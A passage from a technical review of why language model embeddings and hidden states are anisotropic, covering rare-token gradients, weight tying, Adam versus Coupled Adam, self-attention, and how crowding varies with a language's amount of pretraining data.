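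For the general case, Gao and colleagues consider a token that never occurs and hold all other parameters fixed. If some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving the token's embedding along $v$ always lowers the loss, so the best embedding is infinitely long. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, which is the set of all their weighted averages, does not contain the origin. If the origin were a weighted average of the hidden states, the same weighted average of their dot products with $v$ would be zero, so they could not all be negative. In the example, the convex hull of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is the line segment between them, which does not contain the origin, whereas the segment from (3, 1) to (−3, −1) does.

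They also argue that the condition almost always holds in models that apply layer normalisation before predicting. This operation shifts and rescales the numbers in each hidden state so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies them by learned gains $g_k$ and adds learned biases $b_k$. Because the normalised numbers sum to zero, every resulting hidden state satisfies

$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{g_k} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{g_k}$$

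The right side is the same for every hidden state, so all the hidden states lie in one plane. The plane passes through the origin only if the right side is exactly zero, which is very unlikely after training.

But the condition is a poor guide to how strong the push is. With 768 dimensions, gains of 1 and biases of 0.1, the plane lies about 2.8 from the origin, while the hidden states have a length of about 28. The part they share then adds only 0.01 to their average cosine, so the condition can hold for hidden states that are almost isotropic by that measure. The argument also does not apply to newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, whose normalisation neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias.

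For tokens that do occur, but rarely, Gao and colleagues split the loss into a part from sentences without the token and a part from the small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences with it. If the first part is strongly convex with constant $\alpha$, meaning that it curves upwards at least that much everywhere, the squared distance between the best embedding for the whole loss and the best one for the first part alone is at most

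$$\frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $B$ limits the size of the second part and $\beta$ limits how sharply it can curve downwards. The distance shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. Two rare tokens are absent from almost the same sentences, so their best embeddings lie close together.

The push also helps a model assign low probabilities to rare tokens. To make one token 1,000 times less likely than another, the model has to make that token's dot product with the hidden state 6.9 lower than the other's, since 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the output layer has no separate bias for each token, as in GPT-2, the model can do this in every context only by moving the token's embedding against a direction that the hidden states share. Some of the crowding among rare tokens may therefore be useful, because it encodes that they are rare.

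### Tied and untied embeddings

Gao and colleagues' translation model had *tied* embeddings, meaning that one matrix serves as both input and output embeddings. A training update that makes a token less likely as a prediction therefore also changes its input vector. With *untied* embeddings, that update changes only the output vector. The input vector gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text the model reads, so a token that never appears keeps the random direction its input vector started with, although weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks weights, may shorten the vector. The token's output vector still drifts with those of other rare tokens.

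Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that two separate matrices make up 73% of the parameters of Pythia-70M but only 9% of those of Pythia-2.8B. (Pythia is a series of English models with published training checkpoints.) BERT, GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models have untied ones.

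Lopardo and colleagues also measured whether a tied matrix is shaped more by its input role or its output role. They trained a tied version of OLMo-1B, and about 70% of the gradient over the first 1,000 steps, by norm, came from the output side. After a linear alignment, the finished tied matrix was also more similar to the output matrix of an untied OLMo-1B than to its input matrix, with average cosines between corresponding tokens of 0.72 and 0.53. In the untied model, the input vectors had changed less than the output vectors by step 20,000, with average cosines to their starting values of 0.87 and 0.56.

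To test whether the imbalance of gradients causes this resemblance, they multiplied the input gradients by five in a new tied run. The matrix's similarity to the untied output matrix fell slightly, from 0.384 to 0.369, and its similarity to the input matrix rose slightly, from 0.216 to 0.222. Both changes are in the direction the explanation predicts, but they are small, come from single runs, and leave most of the resemblance unexplained.

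Tying thus explains how training pressure on a model's predictions can affect its input vectors. But hidden states can be anisotropic without tying. Qwen3-8B has untied embeddings, and its hidden states are still strongly anisotropic as measured by average cosine similarity.

### The effect of rare tokens on the others

Gao and colleagues' argument is about rare tokens, but almost all pairs of words in their model had a positive cosine. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare tokens affect the rest. They trained a six-layer Transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary into the most frequent 30%, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. In plots of the early training steps, the rare tokens separated from the others first, and the other groups followed.

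Yu and colleagues then trained the same model with the embeddings of the rare tokens frozen at their starting values. The partition score of the whole embedding matrix rose from 0.29 to 0.74. Part of this rise is automatic, because the frozen tokens keep their random directions, but the score of the frequent tokens, which were still trained, also rose from 0.43 to 0.84. In other runs, they unfroze the rare embeddings partway through training. Each time, the rare tokens' score fell steeply, the frequent tokens' score fell after it, and the cosines between the two groups rose. This is good evidence that training the rare embeddings helps cause the others to crowd together, at least in a small model.

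To find out which part of the gradient is responsible, they separated three effects on a rare token. One pulls it towards hidden states for which it is the target. Another pushes it away from hidden states whose target is a common token, and the last pushes it away from those whose target is another rare token. Switching off only the push from other rare tokens hardly changed the partition score, which went from 0.29 to 0.32. Switching off the push from common tokens raised the score and also cut the perplexity on rare tokens to about a tenth of what it was with that push active. (Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better.)

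Yu and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that weakens the push from common tokens on a rare token according to how rarely that token has recently appeared. The partition score rose from 0.38 to 0.81 and perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while total perplexity stayed at 15.51. Much of the gain on rare tokens is expected, because the push lowers their probability. The unchanged total shows that a model can have much less crowded embeddings without predicting text better overall.

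### Why the pushes do not cancel

*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) traced the crowding of token embeddings mostly to a common shift. According to the summary in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025), the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic around their own mean, but the mean lies far from the origin. Subtracting the mean removes most of the anisotropy. Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to the "common enemy effect", in which the embeddings of all tokens except the target move away from the same hidden state.

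Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all output embeddings add up to zero:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big)h = 0$$

Suppose the target has a probability of 0.4 and three other tokens have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The target moves by $+0.6\,\eta h$, and the others move by $-0.3\,\eta h$, $-0.2\,\eta h$ and $-0.1\,\eta h$. These movements sum to zero, so the mean embedding doesn't change. Under plain gradient descent, the output layer can therefore never shift the embeddings as a group. Rare tokens can gather on one side of the origin only if the more common tokens move to the other side and balance them.

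Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. This enlarges the steps for parameters with small gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's average squared gradient is roughly proportional to its frequency, so a token that is 10,000 times rarer than another gets an effective learning rate about 100 times higher. With these larger steps, the pushes on rare tokens outweigh the pulls on common ones, and the mean embedding drifts away from the hidden states. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that rare tokens move first.

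Their remedy, Coupled Adam, uses the same average squared gradient for all token embeddings, so that the movements cancel again. The rest of the model uses ordinary Adam. The table compares the optimisers in models with tied embeddings. Accuracy is the average over several English tasks.

| Parameters and training tokens | Optimiser for the embeddings | Length of mean embedding ÷ average length | Partition score | Test loss | Accuracy |
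|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 | 3.03 | 0.346 |
| 125 million, 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 | 2.97 | 0.350 |
| 125 million, 20 billion | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.00 | 0.346 |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | Adam | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.433 | 0.402 |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.96 | 2.448 | 0.396 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Adam | 0.41 | 0.34 | 2.131 | 0.490 |
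| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.65 | 2.129 | 0.492 |

The square of the ratio in the third column is roughly the average cosine. By this estimate, Coupled Adam lowered the average cosine from about 0.67 to almost 0 in the smallest model. The paired runs differ only in the optimiser for the embeddings, so the drop is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the common shift in these models.

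The effect on performance is much smaller and less consistent. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with Coupled Adam after 26 billion tokens, and the gain in the largest model was tiny and came from a single pair of runs. Gradient descent produced the most isotropic embeddings in the smallest model, but its test loss was higher than Coupled Adam's. Scores improved more on tasks that compare embeddings directly. In the largest model, the correlation between the cosine similarity of word pairs and human similarity ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

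Some shift remained in the larger models even with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause, because the input-side gradients do not have to sum to zero, but they did not test this.

### Frequency, curvature and training settings

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) also explain anisotropy partly by token frequency. They followed token embeddings over the later checkpoints of several models and measured how far each token's vector moved from its average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. The correlation was weaker in EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, at −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's training objective and its balanced sampling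 of languages may explain the difference.

Their theory treats the vectors in a small region as points near a curved surface. Close to any point, the surface is nearly flat and resembles its tangent plane. Frequent tokens stay so close to their centres that they reveal little of the curvature, and training mainly strengthens the tangent directions. To test this, Bernas and colleagues estimated tangent directions from the models' activations during training. These directions captured more of the gradient, and more of its unevenness, than an equal number of directions perpendicular to the surface. If the theory is right, it explains why variance concentrates in a few directions, but it explains less about why the mean moves away from the origin.

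Training settings such as batch size and weight decay also affect how widely the vectors spread. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry a substantial share of the variation. Larger batches consistently raised it and lower weight decay substantially reduced it, but neither had a consistent effect on performance. Two models trained on the same mix of languages can therefore still differ in geometry.

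### Crowding without rare tokens

Rare tokens do not seem to be the only cause of anisotropy, because models without them are anisotropic too. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* tested models that read characters or bytes instead of word fragments. One of them, ByT5, reads and predicts bytes, of which there are only 256. In all the models, the average cosine between hidden states was clearly raised in at least one layer. The models that use characters or bytes for both input and prediction tended to be more anisotropic than those that predict words or word fragments, and ByT5's decoder was extremely anisotropic.

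The same paper found anisotropy in models that do not process text. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Image models varied more. Several Transformers were anisotropic in some layers, but ViT had low values in every layer and MiT was close to isotropic. Most of the convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring parts of an image with fixed filters, were isotropic. Rare word fragments cannot explain these results, although other kinds of uneven data might.

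The paper proposes self-attention as the common cause. In self-attention, the model computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$ from each token's hidden state. It scores every pair of tokens by the dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ and converts each query's scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention is *sharp* when a few tokens get most of the weight.

In an experiment with an untrained BERT layer, adding the same vector to all inputs gave them a shared direction. This moved the attention scores away from zero and concentrated the attention weights on fewer tokens. The outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the size of the added vector. Since a Transformer stacks many such layers, these increases could accumulate.

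Checkpoints of a BERT model show that, over the course of training, the average query and the average key in almost every attention head came to point in similar or opposite directions, their dot product grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper. The paper concludes that training favours sharp attention and that this produces the anisotropy.

The algebra of attention weakens part of this argument. Write each key as the average key $\bar k$ plus an individual part $k'_j$:

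$$q_i\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot\bar k + q_i\cdot k'_j$$

The first term is the same for every token $j$ that query $i$ can attend to, and adding a constant to all scores leaves the weights unchanged. In BERT, therefore, neither a shared direction among the keys nor a large dot product between the average query and the average key affects attention. A shared direction among the queries can sharpen attention, because it raises the scores of the same keys for every query. The observed alignment of queries and keys therefore does not show that sharp attention needs anisotropy, and the paper acknowledges that it establishes only correlations.

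It also reports that in some models, including HuBERT, the average cosine does not rise and fall with the length of the mean hidden state from layer to layer. Their anisotropy could still involve a shared direction, because the paper averaged unscaled vectors, and the length of that mean also changes when all vectors in a layer get longer.

### The Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. These models are ordinary Transformers trained to predict the next token, so neither self-attention nor the standard objective makes anisotropy inevitable. Machina and Mercer also tracked isotropy during training and found that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories had predicted.

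Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk connect this result with Pythia's untied embeddings, which fits their account of the output gradients. But untying alone is not enough to explain it, because all eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, have untied embeddings, and Machina and Mercer single out the large ones.

Small models may be more prone to crowding because they have fewer hidden dimensions relative to the size of their vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens at every size, while its hidden states have 512 dimensions in the smallest model and 2,560 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), another study of Pythia, describes earlier work that linked high cosines in the last layer to this kind of gap between vocabulary size and hidden dimension. This explanation fits the difference between the Pythia models, but not Qwen3-8B, which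 is large and still strongly anisotropic.

Machina and Mercer's analysis suggests that the large Pythia models learn a final layer normalisation that makes their vectors more isotropic. Its gains can shrink an outlier dimension, and its biases can cancel a direction the vectors share. If the isotropy arises there, the hidden states in earlier layers could still be anisotropic, and the conflict with the self-attention account would be smaller than the two papers' titles suggest. Whether sentence embeddings are crowded would also depend on the layer they come from, since vectors taken just before the final normalisation could be crowded even if those taken just after it are not.

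### How the explanations fit together

The accounts of token embeddings are largely compatible. Gao and colleagues identified the push on rare tokens, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk showed why it moves the mean embedding, and Yu and colleagues showed that it affects common tokens too. The exception is the claim that the loss alone shifts all embeddings together, which is wrong because the movements cancel under plain gradient descent.

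None of this explains why the hidden states share a direction to begin with, which the argument about rare tokens takes for granted. Self-attention could supply that direction, in which case it and the loss would both contribute to the crowding. The loss could also reinforce it, because it changes the hidden states as well as the embeddings. Gradient descent moves the final hidden state along

$$w_t - \sum_j p_j w_j$$

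that is, towards the target's embedding and away from the average embedding weighted by probability. Early in training, when all tokens are about equally likely, rare tokens dominate this average because they make up most of the vocabulary. If they have begun to drift one way, the hidden states move the other way, which strengthens the next push. The result would be a feedback loop between output embeddings and final hidden states, but no experiment described here has isolated it.

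The evidence on token embeddings is stronger than the evidence on hidden states, because Yu et al. and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk changed the suspected cause and observed the result. The evidence that self-attention causes the crowding in hidden states comes from comparing finished models, examining an untrained layer, and tracking trends during training. Sentence embeddings are averages of hidden states, so the better-tested explanations for token embeddings apply to them only indirectly. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured only the geometry of the embedding matrix, so their results don't show whether Coupled Adam would spread out sentence embeddings.

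## Are representations more anisotropic in languages with little pretraining data?

In recent open models, representations are usually more anisotropic in languages with little pretraining data, most consistently in the last layer. The best evidence comes from Meyer and Buys, who compared 30 languages in nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They ran FLORES sentences in each language through each model. At every layer, they computed the average cosine similarity between token vectors and the IsoScore of those vectors, then correlated both with the amount of data each language has in MADLAD-400.

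### Thirty languages in nine models

The table gives their rank correlations. A negative correlation for the average cosine means that vectors point in more similar directions in languages with less data. A positive correlation for IsoScore means that variance is spread less evenly in those languages. The percentages are depths in the network.

| Model | Cosine, input embeddings | Cosine, 25% | Cosine, 50% | Cosine, 75% | Cosine, final layer | IsoScore, 50% | IsoScore, final layer |
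|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.52 | −0.84 | −0.89 | −0.88 | −0.88 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.24 | −0.87 | −0.89 | −0.85 | −0.90 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.90 | −0.95 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.56 | −0.76 | −0.85 | −0.82 | −0.73 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.56 | −0.78 | −0.91 | −0.85 | −0.74 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.56 | −0.73 | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.58 | −0.17 | 0.70 |
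| Gemma 3 1B | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.17 | −0.42 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.54 | 0.80 | −0.75 | −0.83 | −0.40 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.52 | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

In the final layer, the correlation with the average cosine ranges from −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B to −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. The correlation with IsoScore ranges from 0.88 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. All 18 correlations have the sign expected if languages with less pretraining data had more crowded representations.

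Not all of these correlations are strong evidence. With 30 languages, the correlation between two unrelated rankings falls beyond ±0.36 about 5% of the time, and is at least as far from zero as −0.25 about 18% of the time. On its own, the result for Gemma 3 12B could easily be chance. The agreement in sign across nine models adds some support, but less than nine independent tests would, because every model processed the same sentences in the same languages.

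Another problem is that data size varies with geography and language family. The 13 languages with the most data are Turkish and 12 European languages, and the other 17 are all African. If every African language had a higher average cosine than every other language, but data size made no difference within either group, the rank correlation would still be −0.74, give or take 0.05.

Llama's final-layer values go well beyond this, so its average cosine must also vary with data size within the groups. The same is true of Qwen3 at half depth, but its final-layer values, −0.58 to −0.74, don't require it. Meyer and Buys also found that in many layers of both models the average cosine falls at every step from the lowest data tier to the highest, which a simple divide between two groups of languages would not produce.

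Before the final layer, the two measures often disagree. At half depth in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with data size is −0.93 for the average cosine but only 0.06 for IsoScore. Low-resource languages have a stronger shared direction there, but their variance is about as even as that of other languages. In the middle of Gemma 3 1B, the measures give opposite results. Languages with less data tend to have a weaker shared direction (correlation 0.47) but less even variance (correlation 0.83). The final layer is the only one where less data goes with more anisotropy on both measures in every model.

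A rank correlation measures how consistent a difference is, so even a tiny difference can produce a perfect correlation. The differences in IsoScore are so small that Meyer and Buys found them hard to show in a plot.

### Script, language coverage and the limits of corpus size

Amharic, which shares no tokens with the other languages, does not fit the pattern of its data tier. Meyer and Buys attribute this exception to its script, Ge'ez. Its hidden states start from a separate set of input embeddings and remain distinct through all the layers. The general trend also holds among the 29 languages in Latin script, so it does not depend on Amharic. But we can't generalize about unfamiliar scripts from one language, and Amharic is also the only Semitic language in the sample, so its grammar or vocabulary could contribute to the difference.

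The positive correlations in Gemma are harder to explain. The average cosine is higher in languages with *more* data a quarter of the way through all three Gemma models, and halfway through the smallest. Unlike Llama and Qwen3, Gemma has a high average cosine in most layers and a sharp drop in the last one. Meyer and Buys suggest several possible reasons, including Gemma's extra normalisation steps and its larger vocabulary, but do not test them. Languages also can't differ as much when averages are high, so small effects unrelated to data size could determine how they rank.

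The gap between languages is largest in Llama, smaller in Qwen3 and smallest in Gemma. Multilingual ability increases in the same order, according to an earlier study that Meyer and Buys cite. Wider language coverage during pretraining may therefore narrow the gap, but three families are too few to separate its effect from those of architecture and training method. Within Gemma, the final-layer correlations are weakest in the largest model, so model size may matter too.

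Corpus size is also only a proxy for the data each model was trained on. Errors in a proxy usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation in Gemma could be stronger than −0.25. Google's undisclosed data mixture may rank the languages differently from MADLAD-400. It is equally possible that Gemma's geometry really depends less on data size.

The correlation also doesn't show that more text would reduce the crowding, since languages with small corpora may also have lower-quality text and higher fertility. When Meyer and Buys trained the models further on text in ten African languages, the final-layer average cosine fell in seven models, by at most 0.105, and rose slightly in the two larger Gemma models.

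### Earlier results from encoders

Research on this question began with encoders, models that read a whole text at once and do not generate it. Two papers used the same Wikipedia samples in six languages. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) compared token embeddings, and Hämmerl and colleagues later compared mean-pooled sentence embeddings. Both papers tested XLM-R and multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on 104 languages. Hämmerl and colleagues also tested a multilingual S-BERT, a version of XLM-R trained further on parallel text to make its sentence embeddings comparable.

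The table gives average cosines in the final layer, with the languages in rough order of pretraining data, from most to least.

| Model and unit | English | Spanish | Arabic | Turkish | Swahili | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, sentences | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| S-BERT, sentences | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| XLM-R, sentences | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
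| mBERT, tokens | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| XLM-R, tokens | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

mBERT's sentence embeddings fit the expected trend fairly well. The rank correlation between data size and average cosine is −0.71, but with only six languages about 7% of random orderings would fit at least as well. XLM-R's averages are all too close to 1 to separate the languages, and their tiny differences even run the wrong way, with English highest and Swahili lowest.

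In mBERT, Arabic representations are more anisotropic than Turkish ones, although the pretraining data contained about twice as much Arabic as Turkish. Hämmerl and colleagues presume that the cause is Arabic's script, since most of the pretraining text was in Latin script.

Swahili is more anisotropic than Sundanese, which has even less data. The gap is small in mBERT but very large in S-BERT, where Swahili's average is more than twice that of any other language. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest poor data quality or tokenization problems as possible causes. They also wonder whether S-BERT's further training included bad Swahili text, but they lacked the documentation to check.

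Other explanations are possible. The Sundanese sample had only 347 sentences, and the samples were not translations of one another, so the Swahili sentences may have been more alike in content. Sundanese may also benefit from related languages with more text, such as Indonesian, with which it shares many words. In any case, the amount of text in a language does not by itself determine the geometry of its representations.

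Between tokens, the trend almost disappears. Rajaee and Pilehvar sampled 1,000 pairs per language, and mBERT's averages differ by only 0.03, which could be partly sampling noise. They also computed the partition score, which gives a different order. In mBERT, Turkish and Sundanese are the most isotropic languages and Arabic is the least. In XLM-R, English is the least isotropic, with a score about a hundred times lower than those of the other five languages. These results show that the trend in mBERT's sentence embeddings does not extend to every measure, but they do not show that scarce data helps, because the partition score changes with the lengths of the vectors.

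Mean pooling may explain why mBERT's average cosine similarity varies across languages by 0.20 between sentences but only 0.03 between tokens. If the average between tokens is 0.25 in both English and Swahili, mean pooling gives an average between sentences of 0.50 when each sentence is equivalent to three independent tokens and 0.67 when it is equivalent to six. These values are close to the observed averages of 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili.

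A Swahili sentence could effectively contain more independent tokens because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces, or because its hidden states have less in common with each other. If they have less in common, averaging them cancels more of the differences between sentences, even though single tokens are no more crowded. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different versions of mBERT.

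The different versions of mBERT may also explain a disagreement over outlier dimensions. Rajaee and Pilehvar found no important ones in mBERT, but Hämmerl and colleagues found several. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that their version distinguishes capital letters and the one in the earlier paper does not. They also looked for outliers in sentence embeddings, where averaging tokens reduces the standard deviation, so a dimension more easily passes a threshold of three standard deviations.

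In the final layer, the disagreement is mostly about this threshold, and neither paper found a dimension that contributed more than about 0.04 to the average cosine. In layer 8, Hämmerl and colleagues found two dimensions that together contributed 0.55 of the average cosine of 0.73 between sentences. Rajaee and Pilehvar did not examine that layer.

Outlier dimensions do not seem to explain the differences between languages. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the largest one in XLM-R contributed between 88% and 90% of the average cosine similarity between tokens in each of the six languages they tested.

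### Multilingual and monolingual models

Sharing a model with many other languages might make a language's representations more anisotropic, as scarce data might, because the languages compete for the same dimensions. Early comparisons of multilingual and monolingual models gave conflicting results. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that English tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 in mBERT and 0.34 in the English BERT, so the multilingual model was less anisotropic. But XLM-R was more anisotropic than its English counterpart, RoBERTa, with averages of 0.96 and 0.77.

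Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, reached the opposite conclusion about BERT. They drew random pairs of words, 2,183 in English and 1,318 each in French, Spanish and Greek, and compared the representations of one occurrence of each word in context. In all four languages, the representations were clearly more similar in mBERT than in a BERT model for that language alone. Their sample contained only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, whereas randomly drawn tokens also include function words and word fragments. They also used the case-sensitive version of mBERT. Either difference could explain the conflict.

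Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, made a broader comparison of ten English, ten Spanish and four multilingual encoders, using short sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb". For their main measure, they subtracted the mean from the token vectors of each sentence and averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) over all pairs. In a regression that controlled for layer, language and model size, multilingual models scored 0.02 lower than monolingual ones, so they were less isotropic. The difference grew in later layers.

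The number of tokens may explain much of this difference. If $n$ vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average cosine is $-1/(n-1)$ in any model, so the average cosine distance is

$$1 + \frac{1}{n-1}$$

This is 1.17 for seven tokens and 1.14 for eight, so one extra token lowers the score by about 0.02. Trott and Rivière found that multilingual models did split words into more tokens, with 0.23 more for the ambiguous word ("lamb") and 0.43 more for the word that clarifies it ("marinated"). The formula is only approximate because real vectors differ in length, and it does not explain why the gap grew in later layers.

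Two other measures support the conclusion better. Multilingual models also had a lower average cosine distance without centring, and their tokens were more similar to the mean of their sentence. Unless the fragments of a word closely resemble one another, extra tokens would normally lower this similarity, because each token makes up less of the mean.

Multilingual encoders therefore seem somewhat less isotropic than monolingual ones, at least in later layers. But the four multilingual models in this study are old, and the comparison covers only English and Spanish, which have plenty of data. Trott and Rivière also note that their results are correlational. The pattern does not hold for all newer models. Holmström and colleagues measured hidden states across ten languages and found an average cosine of 0.99 in the mostly English OPT-6.7B, compared with 0.90 in the multilingual XGLM-4.5B and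 0.95 in the multilingual BLOOM-7.1B.

### How far the trend extends

A small study, *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), supports the trend. It compared the same questions in English and Khmer, a low-resource language with its own script, after centring the vectors so that a shared direction could not affect the measure. The participation ratio was 26.3 for English and 15.9 for Khmer, and retaining 95% of the variance took 116 directions in English and 103 in Khmer.

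The paper interprets Khmer's smaller space favourably, as more compact and with less irrelevant detail. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the term "degeneration", and these numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the smaller space is good or bad. Khmer also differs from English in many ways besides the amount of data.

The most recent evidence for whole sentences comes from a model that matches images with captions. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon et al., 2026) examined the text encoder of MetaCLIP-2, using 3,600 captions in each language for the same set of images. The paper reported cosine distances, which the following table converts to average cosines.

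| Group | Average cosine between captions |
|---|---|
| High-resource | German 0.29, French 0.32, Spanish 0.34, Korean 0.39, English 0.42, Chinese 0.44 |
| Low-resource | Bengali 0.35, Hindi 0.38, Telugu 0.46, Filipino 0.57, Swahili 0.62 |

Low-resource languages average 0.48 and high-resource ones 0.37, but the groups overlap, with Bengali and Hindi less crowded than English. Script does not explain the pattern, because the two most crowded languages, Swahili and Filipino, use the Latin alphabet. Mean pooling cannot be responsible either, since MetaCLIP-2 takes its text embedding from the end-of-text token. But the model learned to match captions with images, so its geometry may not resemble that of an ordinary language model.

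More training data does not always make representations more isotropic. *Exploring Representational Disparities Between Multilingual and Bilingual Translation Models* (2023) compared translation models trained at two scales. The larger-scale models had less isotropic hidden states (lower IsoScores) in the decoder, which produces the translation, and in almost all cases also in the encoder, which reads the source. These models also had more attention heads and wider intermediate layers, so data was not the only difference. Even so, the result suggests that a pattern found across languages within one model may not hold across models with different amounts of training.

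The trend is most robust for tokens in the final layer, where it holds for both the average cosine and IsoScore and in all three model families, though only weakly in the largest Gemma model. In earlier layers, Llama and Qwen3 show the trend only when it is measured with the average cosine, and in Gemma it depends on the layer. The older encoders barely show it between tokens. The nine models Meyer and Buys studied are all open, date from 2024 and 2025, and have at most 12 billion parameters, so the trend may be weaker or stronger in the largest current models.

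For sentences, the evidence covers only a few languages in mBERT, S-BERT and MetaCLIP-2. Meyer and Buys did not measure sentence embeddings, but the formula for mean pooling can be used to predict how they would compare from the token results. If sentences in two languages have similar numbers of tokens and their tokens are equally related, the language with the higher average cosine between tokens will also have the higher average cosine between sentences. Higher fertility in low-resource languages would widen the gap.

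## Why would a language absent from pretraining fare worse still?

The claim that unseen languages are even more anisotropic than low-resource ones is mostly an extrapolation. None of the studies described so far measured the average cosine in a language known to be missing from a model's pretraining data. Meyer and Buys could not tell whether any of their 30 languages was missing, because the developers of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have not disclosed their data. Hämmerl and colleagues compared six languages, all of which were in the pretraining data.

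The closest evidence to a direct measurement comes from *KinyaEmbed* (2026), which tested mE5-large, a multilingual sentence encoder, on 222 pairs of Kinyarwanda sentences that people had rated for relatedness. The cosines lay between 0.82 and 0.96, whatever the rating. An encoder trained specifically on Kinyarwanda produced cosines from 0.15 to 0.98, which correlated with the ratings at 0.71. *KinyaEmbed* concludes that mE5 confines Kinyarwanda to a narrow cone because the model has to cover too many languages.

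But the pairs were not random, and the paper does not compare Kinyarwanda with another language in mE5. High cosines are also normal for this encoder, and its developers warn that they usually lie between 0.7 and 1 because of a training setting. It is also unclear whether mE5 was trained on any Kinyarwanda. It started from XLM-R, whose list of pretraining languages does not include Kinyarwanda, but its further training may have added some.

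Researchers could easily run a proper test by comparing the average cosine on translated text for languages inside and outside a model's pretraining data. The developers of mBERT and XLM-R published their lists of languages, and *Glot500* (2023) extended XLM-R to about 500. According to *Taxi1500* (2023), *Glot500* already reports results separately for the languages in XLM-R's pretraining data and for the rest. The test would have to avoid XLM-R's final layer, where the average cosine between sentences is already so close to 1 that an unseen language could hardly score higher.

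Until someone runs this test, the argument that unseen languages fare even worse depends on how missing data would cause crowding. Several mechanisms are plausible, and which ones apply depends largely on the language's script.

### Scripts replaced by unknown tokens

Some tokenizers replace any text they cannot represent with a placeholder, the unknown token. *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too* (Ebrahimi and Church, 2024) reports how often this happens in scientific abstracts. With the tokenizer of SciBERT, an English-only encoder, 93% of the tokens in Chinese abstracts were unknown tokens, compared with 0.06% with XLM-R's tokenizer. SciBERT's share exceeded 60% in 14 of the 50 languages other than English, while XLM-R's stayed below 3% in all of them.

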